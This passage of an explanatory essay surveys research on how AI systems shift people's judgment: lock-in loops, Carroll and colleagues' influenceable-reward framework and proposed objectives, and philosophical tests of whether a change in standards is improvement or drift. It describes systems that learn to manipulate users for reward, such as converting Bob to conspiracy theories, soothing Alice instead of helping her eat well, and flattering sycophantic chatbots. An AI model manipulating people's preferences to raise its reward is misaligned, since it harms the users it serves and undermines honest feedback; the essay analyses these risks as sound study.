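Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that when a model keeps learning from the people it influences, the loop strengthens whatever beliefs are already common, until alternatives disappear and a false belief becomes very hard to change.

One mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person repeatedly makes a noisy measurement of it. The AI system collects everyone's beliefs and reports a combined estimate, which people then merge with their own evidence. They treat the report as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they told the system earlier. As a result, they count their own beliefs twice and report back with more confidence, and the system passes that added confidence on to everyone.

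How far this goes depends on two levels of trust. The system gives each person's stated confidence a weight λ₁, and each person gives the system's a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally reliable to one's own, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of its stated confidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost surely fails to reach the true value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

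and almost surely reaches it otherwise. The left side is the share of the system's confidence that returns to it after one trip through the population. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, it is 0.81, so an echo shrinks to about 12% of its original strength after ten trips. With both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21, and the same echo grows to nearly seven times its original strength. New measurements add only a fixed amount of real evidence each round, so the growing echo eventually drowns them out and early errors become permanent.

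The threshold may be harder to cross than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people may trust each member of a group less as the group grows. In the basic model, people never lower their trust in the system, however often their own measurements contradict it. "False" here means not exactly right, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the group ends up badly wrong or only slightly off.

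Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play both 100 people with opinions on a contested question and an authority that summarised those opinions for everyone. The group moved to one extreme on all four questions tested. Because one model played every part and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

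For real use, they turned to WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over a year. They arranged the ideas in these conversations into a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of branches and general ones nearer the trunk, and measured diversity as

diversity = 1 − log(average of T / B) / log(T)

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree. For two concepts picked at random from the conversations, B is the number of concepts in the smallest branch that contains both. If the tree has a million concepts and each random pair shares a branch of 1,000, the diversity is 0.5. Diversity is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

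The diversity of what people wrote on moral, political and religious topics fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The evidence better supported the more specific prediction that diversity would decline after model updates. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three dates when a newer version of a model replaced an older one. When Qiu and colleagues followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the losses were statistically significant.

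A sudden change on the date of an update is better evidence than a slow decline, which could have many causes. But other things could have changed on the same dates. A new version may also lead people to different topics because its abilities differ, even without a feedback loop through human data. The measure counts what people bring up, and someone can stop mentioning an opinion without giving it up. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and would like to see randomised experiments.

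### Whether new material prevents convergence

Most of these systems gave people back something they already had. The face classifier returned their bias, and the authority in the simulation returned their opinions. Commercial chatbots do this too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 11 leading AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than other people did. An open-ended system has to keep producing things its observers do not expect, so it could not remain open-ended by repeating what they already think.

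This is some reason to expect less convergence. Qiu and colleagues say that AI abilities that do not come from humans may work against lock-in, and suggest that diversity sometimes rose in their data because people had learned to make better use of versatile models. The machine players in the network puzzles likewise led people away from a shared habit of avoiding losses.

But the machines' strategy then spread in its place. This was an improvement, because the scores showed that the strategy worked, and an accurate system should make people's answers more alike when a question has a right answer. Without such scores, a strategy that was merely fashionable could spread in the same way.

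The equation for the illustration judge's standard suggests that novelty alone may do little to keep people's standards different. Suppose two judges' standards start 10 points apart on the scale from matte to glossy. Both judges see the same pictures, and each picture moves both standards a tenth of the way towards it. The gap then shrinks by a tenth every round, wherever the picture lies on the scale. If the system keeps showing one familiar style, both standards settle in one place, and if it shows a new style each time, they keep moving together. In either case, they are 1.2 points apart after 20 rounds.

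New evidence does not prevent lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model either. In their general theorem, every participant, including any AI system, takes a new measurement every round, yet the group still misses the truth once trust crosses the threshold. The evidence accumulates at a steady rate, too slowly to overcome the multiplying effect of participants repeating one another's beliefs. However, the theorem covers one fixed question, while an open-ended system keeps raising new ones on which beliefs have not had time to become entrenched.

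A system can also keep producing new ideas without changing a person's opinion. It might invent one argument after another for something she already believes. If each argument were novel and helped her anticipate later ones, the series would count as open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition. She would understand the arguments better while becoming steadily harder to persuade of anything else.

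Whether people see the same things probably matters more than how new those things are. If one judge saw only glossy pictures and the other only matte ones, the same equation would keep the two judges apart or drive them further apart. Personalised systems might preserve variety this way, but Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Each judge would still move with her own system, and their disagreement would be evidence only that their systems had moved in different directions.

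## What happens when the system is steered by the changed judgment

When the illustration judge approves a picture, the system keeps it and builds on it. Her standard therefore affects the next pictures, which in turn affect her standard. So far the judge has only reacted to pictures, but a system that plans ahead can also learn which pictures will make her easier to please.

### How approval returns to the system

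Sometimes people choose the artifacts themselves. A furniture designer might look at twenty generated chairs, keep three and ask for variations on them. A model trained on people's choices can choose for them instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

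A reward model can score far more artifacts than people have time to judge, but its scores reflect the standards people had when they made the comparisons it was trained on. It may also exaggerate those standards, as the face classifier did when it turned a slight bias towards "sad" into a strong one.

A filter can stay frozen after its first training, or its owners can keep retraining it on people's current judgments. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar division among alignment methods. Some aim at a fixed set of values, and others use personalisation to aim at whatever the user currently seems to prefer. Neither allows for changes in the user or in society.

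A frozen filter can go out of date even when no AI system is influencing anyone. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, and people changed their answers to these about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. In three of four tests on the least consistent people, a model trained on one session made more and more errors over time.

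Retraining keeps the filter up to date with the judge's standard but also passes on any drift in it. Suppose the filter always picks a picture 1 point glossier than the standard it last learned from the judge, and each picture moves her standard a tenth of the way towards it. With a frozen filter, her standard can rise by at most 1 point. Over 100 rounds, retraining after every picture raises it by 10 points, as in the step-by-step model, while retraining every 10 rounds raises it by about 6.5 and every 50 rounds by about 2. Retraining less often slows the rise, but the filter must be frozen for the rise to eventually stop.

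### A reward that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her health worries earns more reward than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although this might have horrified her at the start.

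To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an AI system that acts in steps to earn as much reward as possible. In the usual version, a single reward function scores every step. Theirs, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of possible "cognitive states" of the person. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
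- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

Because θ′ appears in the fourth part, the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. The last part lets a person in one state of mind evaluate what happens when she is in another. For example, she can object now to a future in which she is happily manipulated.

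The reward function R_θ covers more than a standard here, since it also changes when someone learns a fact. A change in R_θ may come from broadening, revision or drift, and the framework does not distinguish between them.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy, or way of acting, is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Someone then has to decide which state's evaluation counts. Using a single reward function that treats the person's views as one more fact about the world doesn't avoid this decision, because the function would still have to score each step from one of those views.

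### When it pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In their main example, a system can either do nothing or show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. He would give these scores:

| What the system does | Score from Bob's original views | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
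| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original views, and the system adds up the scores he gives at each step, based on his views at the time. He gives the first conspiracy theory −100 points because he dislikes it. He then becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each later one +100.

| Steps in the plan | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
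|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

After two steps, the loss and the gain cancel out, and doing nothing is still 20 points ahead. From the third step on, changing Bob's views comes out ahead. The system can choose this plan without being hostile to Bob or preferring conspiracy theories.

One could object that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first score should be much lower than −100. It would have to be below −800 to protect him in a plan of 10 steps, and below −8,900 in a plan of 100 steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the original Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, the conspiracy theorist he becomes may do the same, and neither would have a reason to stop. They also note that philosophers and economists dispute whether the scores of a person's earlier and later selves can be added together.

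Carroll and colleagues prove that other numbers can give the same result in a class of simple cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the original one. When the plan is long enough, changing the person is always the best policy if the best average score after the change is higher than anything the system could achieve without it. This is because any loss from making the change happens once, while the benefit keeps growing.

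Planning only two steps ahead would protect Bob, but short plans can favor clickbait. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a system could pursue. In the table, Bob starts with his original views and the plan has at least three steps. Some of the names are simplified.

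| Objective | Whose judgment scores each step | What the system does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The person as they are at that step | Shows conspiracy theories |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Nothing |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Shows conspiracy theories |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Nothing |
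| Constrained | The current person, but the system may not alter how the person develops | Nothing |
| Myopic | The current person, looking only one step ahead | Nothing |
| Privileged | One version of the person that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Nothing |

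Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to the current objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. That objective gave the system a reason to convert Bob, even though it seems respectful.

The final objective is worse for Bob, because his original views don't count at all. Even in a one-step plan, a conspiracy theory scores 100 from the person it has just converted, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to how chatbots are usually trained, where people judge a response after reading it and can be won over by flattery, an authoritative tone or hidden information. The comparison is loose, and the paper also lists chatbot training under the myopic objective, but it explains why it is risky to judge an artifact only after it has affected the person judging it.

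The initial objective protects Bob if he starts with his original views, but it keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one. It can also lead a system to change someone it is supposed to leave alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he then hates it.

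The natural-shift objective accounts for how people change anyway. It estimates what the person would have thought at each step without the system, and uses those views to score what happens. But it doesn't reward the system for helping someone develop further than they would have without it. The system also still pushes the poet into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without it.

The constrained objective rules out any influence, so in most of the examples the system can only do nothing. A teacher under the same rule could not teach anything that changed what students care about.

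A system with the myopic objective has no incentive to change Bob's views for later gain, but it can still influence him for immediate gain, for example with clickbait. It would also keep showing conspiracy theories to someone who already believes them.

The privileged objective works if the designers choose the right version of the person, and the other seven objectives are largely ways to avoid that choice. One candidate is the person as they would be if they were fully informed and had thought carefully, but nobody can put people in that state and ask them. The poet's case shows a further problem, which is that serving any one version of a person can lead the system to turn them into another.

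The unambiguously desirable objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if

total score from θ under the policy ≥ total score from θ if the system does nothing, for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making things worse for another. This allows influence that every version welcomes. When the versions disagree as strongly as the two Bobs, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

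### One chair designer under four objectives

Suppose an open-ended system invents chairs for a furniture company, and reviewers score what it shows them each month. The system can show nothing, refine familiar chairs or present strange new ones. One month of strange chairs changes the reviewers' judgment permanently. The scores are invented:

| What the system shows that month | Score from the original reviewers | Score from the changed reviewers |
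|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar chairs | 3 | 1 |
| Strange chairs | −4 | 6 |

Under the initial objective, a six-month plan contains only familiar chairs, because the original reviewers would give them a total of 18 points and strange ones −24. The reviewers therefore never learn whether the strange chairs had any merit.

Under the current objective, the system shows strange chairs every month. It loses 4 points in the first month and gains 6 in each of the other five, for a total of 26, while familiar chairs would total 18. Over three months, familiar chairs would score 9 points and strange chairs 8, so the reviewers' future taste could depend on how far ahead someone set the system to plan.

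Under the final objective, strange chairs win 6 points to 3 even in a one-month plan. Over six months, the changed reviewers give them 36 points. At the end, the company would see very satisfied reviewers and no sign that they would have objected before their judgment changed.

The unambiguously desirable objective is less restrictive here than it was with Bob. Six months of familiar chairs pass, scoring 18 from the original reviewers and 6 from the changed ones. One month of strange chairs and five of familiar ones also pass, with 11 points from each group. So do two months of strange chairs and four of familiar ones, with 4 points from the original reviewers and 16 from the changed ones. A third month of strange chairs would fail, because the original reviewers' total would drop to −3.

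Pursuing this objective can therefore permanently change people's judgment and still meet their original standards, as long as it gives them enough of what they originally wanted. The objective also doesn't determine which of the three plans to use, because any plan that is better for one version of the reviewers is worse for the other.

This test would be much harder to apply to a real open-ended system, because someone would need to know every way the reviewers could come to judge chairs, including chairs not yet invented. Each additional possibility can only make the test stricter. For example, if the reviewers could also reach a state in which they gave every new chair −1, the system could pass only by showing nothing.

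### Lock-in under a frozen filter

The familiar chairs are a mild example of lock-in. Because the filter is frozen, the reviewers never see what might have changed their minds. If the strange chairs were better for people's backs, neither the reviewers nor the company would find out from this system.

A system that plans ahead can also prevent a change in preferences that would otherwise have happened. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person starts out caring about the score and about delivering finished soups, but would come to enjoy putting onions into pots more by doing it. A robot that serves only the person's initial preferences would block their way to a pot, even when adding an onion would help the team, because they might deliver fewer soups after trying it.

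Similarly, if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later returns to the views he held before he became one, a system that uses the initial objective will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, whatever he now wants. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient called Charlie approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

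Retraining the filter may come too late. If the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories when someone updates the filter. The updated filter will then reflect a preference that the old one helped to preserve. The people retraining the filter would need information besides his current approval to break this loop.

### Corruption or growth

Carroll and colleagues' most important result for judging such changes is a second story with the same numbers as the first. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can do nothing or nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being nudged. The nudge makes her energetic, and she then gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being nudged. Once energetic, she also wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired.

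If we replace "tired" with "original views", "energetic" with "conspiracy theorist" and "nudge" with "conspiracy theory" in Diana's story, we get Bob's story. The possible actions, the scores and the way each action changes the person are the same in both. Yet many people will think that the system corrupts Bob and helps Diana.

If they are right in both cases, a general rule based only on the scores and how they change will be wrong about either Bob or Diana, because it must treat them alike. Optimizing the current objective gets Diana off the couch but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Optimizing the initial objective or the unambiguously desirable objective leaves both of them as they are, which protects Bob but doesn't help Diana.

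Carroll and colleagues leave open whether nudging Diana is right. She may need the rest, and a trainer that overrides her wishes may be paternalistic. Their argument holds as long as two situations with the same structure could call for different actions.

This goes further than the earlier point that a log of approvals can look the same after learning and after drift. A log leaves out much, such as what people would have approved in other circumstances. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has all this missing information, including how a person in every possible state of mind would score every action. Even then, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether a change is for the better.

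The description leaves out whether the conspiracy theories are false and whether exercise is good for Diana, and a system that knew these things could tell the cases apart. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such gaps, but think that filling them all would be very hard in practice. They add that a designer can easily write a special rule for Bob and another for Diana, but a social media system may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics in ways that nobody listed in advance.

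For the chair reviewers, the missing information might be why their scores for the strange chairs rose from −4 to 6. If they have discovered that the chairs support the back better, the change is broadening. If the chairs now look normal to them and they can give no other reason, it is drift. The scores would be the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the reviewers or test the chairs to find out which it is.

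### By-products and rewarded influence

A system can change people's judgment even when doing so doesn't increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its random actions may still change what people want, but its reward doesn't depend on whether they do.

They count this as an incentive for influence because every policy that does well on the objective changes how the person develops. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed a narrower definition, under which a system has such an incentive if being able to set the person's preferences directly would let it change its score. By that definition, the random system has no incentive to influence anyone.

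When we know the scores, as in the chair example, we can tell whether a plan works by changing the reviewers or changes them only as a by-product. Under the current objective, six months of strange chairs earn 26 points. The same chairs would have earned −24 if the reviewers had kept their original judgment, so the plan succeeds only because it changes the reviewers. If the system were instead rewarded for the variety of its chairs, it would earn the same points whether or not the reviewers changed, so any effect on them would be a by-product.

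The choice of safeguard depends on whether a system is rewarded for changing people or changes them as a by-product. If it is rewarded, better planning can make it better at changing them, and a sensible first step is to remove the reward. Removing the reward won't prevent changes that are a by-product. A picture generator that makes glossy images because they are easier to produce could change the illustration judge's taste as much as one that had learned to influence it.

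Some researchers have assumed that influence is usually less harmful when it is a by-product than when a system's training rewards it. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, partly because simulations of recommender systems by Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the assumption fails in many real settings. They therefore use the broader definition.

### Limits on influence

More recent work tries to limit influence without ruling it out. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so alignment should govern how they do it. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but may use only policies that meet certain conditions. There are five:

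- The system must not cause too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- At the end, the person must not look back on what happened with too much regret.
- The person's preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
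- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should favour actions that keep the person's options open.

The condition on factual errors adds information that the scores lack. It could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because false conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate, while a workout wouldn't necessarily affect the accuracy of hers. It wouldn't help with the chairs if the reviewers' taste changed without their getting any facts wrong. The condition on regret has the same weakness as the final objective, because Bob would already be a contented conspiracy theorist when he looked back, so he wouldn't regret the change.

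To limit how far preferences move, Kanwal and Tran measure the gap at each step between the person's expected preferences and the baseline. They set two limits:

gap at step t ≤ δ, for every t

sum of the gaps at all steps ≤ B

The paper describes δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the total distance from the baseline at any moment. The distance limit is better for the illustration judge, because under a speed limit, small, steady changes could add up to a large one.

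The limit on the sum is harder to justify. If a system moves someone's preferences by 1 point and then leaves them there, the gap adds 1 to the sum at every step. With B at 100, that single change uses up the whole budget after 100 steps. Over a long enough time, any fixed budget rules out every lasting change, including good ones.

Much also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be what a human tutor would do. They accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Someone still has to decide which path is acceptable, much as someone has to choose the right version of the person for the privileged objective.

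Kanwal and Tran criticise the unambiguously desirable objective because doing nothing always passes its test, and they expect it to recommend inaction in many real cases. The chair example suggests that whether it does so depends on how strongly a person's possible judgments disagree. Kanwal and Tran's own conditions are not yet ready to use either. They call their formalism a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how strict the limits should be.

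### Giving recent judgments more weight

Another approach is to keep retraining the filter but count recent judgments more heavily, as in a method by Son and colleagues that Keswani and colleagues cite. For example, if each month's judgments count half as much as the next month's, the latest month makes up about half of the total weight, and everything older than six months makes up less than 2%.

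This method assumes that the chair reviewers' newer judgments are better, which is what's in question. It is a good way to keep up with reviewers who have learned something, but if they have drifted, the filter soon loses almost all trace of their original standard.

Keswani and colleagues' kidney study shows how hard it is to check that assumption. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, and their choices fit two explanations. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their later answers were the better guide, or they may have been tired and taken shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers were.

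None of these three papers tests whether a proposed rule protects people's judgment from a system that influences it. Carroll and colleagues compare their objectives on small constructed examples, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiment. The kidney study followed real people as they answered questions, but no AI system used their answers to decide what to show them next. Keswani and colleagues recommend that future studies also ask people why they made their choices.

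## When a change of standards counts as an improvement

Carroll and colleagues showed that the scores people give cannot be used to tell whether a system has corrupted Bob or helped Diana, so a test for improvement needs other information. One could ask the person about the change before or after it happens, consult better judges, look at how the change happened, or check whether other people reach the same view on their own. Philosophers have examined all these approaches, mostly without AI in mind, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

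### Approval afterwards

The simplest test is to ask people whether they are glad they changed. It works for many acquired tastes. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes taking up rock climbing and at first measuring success by the difficulty of his climbs, which made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and he now comes home from climbing trips restored and happy. His happiness is good evidence that the new standard suits him, because he had also lived by the old one and had not come to like it.

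Often, though, the process that changes someone also makes them approve of the change. In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, Jon Elster uses the fox to question the idea that a just choice is one that satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he believed he couldn't have them. Elster calls wants shaped in this way adaptive preferences.

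If the system makes only glossy pictures, the judge of illustrations may, like the fox, decide that the matte ones she can't have are dull anyway. Asking whether she is happy with the glossy pictures would not reveal this.

In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and when you ask them for advice, they tell you it is fabulous. But becoming a vampire also changes what people enjoy, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

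People's approval of a change in their own standards can be very weak evidence that the change was an improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people whose standards have improved are glad of the change, and so are 90% of people whose standards have drifted. If improvement and drift are equally likely beforehand, learning that someone is glad raises the probability of improvement from 50% to 51%, while learning that she regrets the change lowers it to 33%. Regret is therefore worth recording even where approval provides almost no evidence of improvement.

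Asking whether a person approves of her own wants on reflection does little to repair the test if the influence being judged also shaped the values she reflects with. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes she did not have such disobedient feelings. Her reflective view supports her upbringing, yet many people would think her reluctance is more truly her own.

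### Sour grapes and deliberate change

Adjusting one's wants to what is possible can be sensible. A runner with a bad knee might deliberately learn to love swimming. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it, although the runner and the fox in the sour grapes fable both end up content with what they can get.

In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Luc Bovens argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. The fox changes his mind about these grapes without changing his reasons for liking grapes in general. If the illustration judge calls every matte picture from the system dull but still admires matte prints for their quiet surfaces, her verdict conflicts with her reasons for liking matte prints. Testing for coherence would miss a more thorough drift, in which she came to dislike all matte surfaces.

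Colburn instead looks at whether the influence is covert, meaning that the person must be unaware of what explains her preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they hung too high. This suggests an easy test, which is to tell people how their preference arose and see whether they keep it.

But some drift would pass that test. Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become rare, and the students' idea of blue still widened. The students may not have realised that the rarity was affecting their answers, so the warning was not quite the explanation Colburn has in mind. The illustration judge, though, could accept the full explanation, that she likes gloss because she has seen so much of it, and still like it.

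### Approval beforehand

Asking people in advance whether they approve of a change avoids the problem of the change itself producing their approval. Bob's refusal to become a conspiracy theorist seems to deserve respect, but the chair reviewers would also have refused chairs that might have been better for their backs.

Paul (2019) argues that in some cases nobody can give an informed answer beforehand. A person deciding whether to become a vampire may know as much as any human can and still not know what being a vampire is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and she could not have learned this any other way, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences, her goals or the way she lives.

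Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, is an example of the epistemic kind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Paul argues that you can't learn how you will value the taste from other people's descriptions, such as "it smells like dead rats". You can still decide whether to try it, because a bad mouthful does little harm. The decision is much harder if the experience would also replace the preferences you are using to decide, because you then don't know what the result will be like or whether your present preferences are the right ones to judge it by.

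This makes both consent and refusal less informative. The chair reviewers might refuse the strange chairs because they can't imagine living with them, or agree because they expect them to be only mildly novel. Letting them sit in a few would help, as tasting durian does. But it wouldn't show them how chairs look to someone who has lived with strange ones for years, and anyone who could tell them has already changed.

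It also matters how far in advance we ask. If we ask the illustration judge every morning about the next day's slightly glossier picture, she will say yes each time, although she would have said no if we had asked her about the last picture at the start.

### Reaching for a value one does not yet grasp

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* suggests how a person could reasonably agree to a change without knowing what it will be like. Someone bored by classical music may suspect she is missing something and take a class. She can't yet say what is good about the music, because learning that is the purpose of the class. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning they rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of a value she hopes to understand better.

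The student accepts that her present judgment falls short, and she approves of trying to find out what she might come to love. She doesn't have to approve of it in advance. Go professionals may be doing something similar when they practise moves they can't explain. The programs' wins would be their reason for expecting that there is something to understand.

Aspiration is a reply to the claim that such changes can never be reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that they turn out well. The student's suspicion may be wrong. A teacher who is good at seeming profound could make her feel that she is close to a great truth, and after two years of effort she might mistake familiarity for having found it.

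Many good changes also happen to people who never aspired to them. Nguyen notes that, on Callard's account, aspiration must begin with a desire to become someone who has the value. He avoided most exercise for two decades because he thought of it as burning calories on a treadmill. Then he tried one sport after another and found distance running calming, trail running thrilling and rock climbing a kind of puzzle. An illustration judge who is only doing her job could likewise come across a better standard.

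### Hume's good judges

If the changed person is not a reliable witness, perhaps somebody else is. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume held that the standard in matters of beauty is the joint verdict of good critics. Such critics have five traits:

- good sense
- a delicate taste, which notices small differences
- practice with the kind of work they are judging
- experience of comparing different works
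- freedom from prejudice

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. The key shows that both men had tasted something real.

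Hume's list suggests a test for changes of standard, though he was not writing about them. A change is probably for the better if the person also gains more of these traits, or if it brings her judgments closer to those of judges who have them. A month of glossy pictures gives the illustration judge plenty of practice but very little comparison. We would have more reason to trust her new taste if she had spent the month on many kinds of pictures and could now detect flaws she used to miss.

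The usual objection to Hume is that his account is circular. Good works are the ones good critics approve of, and we seem to recognise good critics by their approval of good works. Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that we can identify some of a good critic's traits without deciding which works are good. The key in the cask is one way to test delicacy. Hiding the artist's name from a critic would test for one sort of prejudice.

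Practice is harder to defend as a sign of better judgment, because its value depends on what someone has practised on. If any pictures count, then someone who has practised on a thousand glossy ones is an expert. Counting only good pictures requires us to know already which ones are good.

Hume also accepted that good judges can differ without either being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. His standard has changed twice, perhaps without any argument or gain in understanding, and it would be odd to call him improved or corrupted.

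Using Hume's test on an AI system would require judges whom the system has not already influenced. Comparable judges who have not seen the system's earlier artifacts would meet that requirement, but they might lack the practice they need to understand the latest ones.

### How the change came about

Perhaps we should judge the process instead of the people. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper. She argues that people's values can be changed in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones.

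Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate even if its policies are bad. In one of her examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love jazz. Elsa comes to love it too, but only because she has joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. We can object to how Elsa came to love jazz without deciding whether jazz is worth loving.

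For Ammann, the main difference is how much people direct the change themselves and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case falls between Daniel's and Elsa's, and Ammann considers it ambiguous. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing videos about it. Finley could have stopped watching, but never set out to explore jazz, and the company's commercial interests helped determine what came next. Most people who watch an open-ended system are probably more like Finley than like Daniel or Elsa.

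Ammann's test rules out some good changes. For example, becoming a parent alters what people care about, and they can't stop halfway. She accepts that a rule about legitimacy will sometimes forbid a change that would be good from several points of view, because she thinks having no such rule risks much worse outcomes.

Some drift also passes the test, because people can be free to question a standard and still have no reason to change it. For example, nobody prevented the illustration judge from taking a break or looking at other pictures.

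### Reasons that others can check

*AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, an essay by a researcher who writes as andreiski, describes how reasons can change standards even in matters of taste. The canon of great literature changed partly because feminist critics showed systematically how earlier critics had left out women writers, and postcolonial critics showed how Western canons had helped to justify colonial power. Someone who disagrees can read the same books and answer the arguments. As andreiski acknowledges, institutions and historical events also influenced the canon, and it would be hard to work out how much of the change the arguments caused.

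Geometry provides a cleaner case, which andreiski takes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces is:

corners − edges + faces = 2

Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is corners − edges + faces = 2. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but not for a picture frame with mitred corners (16 − 32 + 16 = 0). Mathematicians who had believed the formula for all such solids then had a reason to state more carefully which ones it covered. Anyone can check that reason by counting, whether or not they like the new definition.

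A stated reason may still have nothing to do with why someone changed. In a related experiment from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice the switch, and they explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. The illustration judge might just as sincerely explain that gloss brings out depth. To test whether that is her reason, someone could show her a glossy picture with no more depth than a matte one and see which she prefers.

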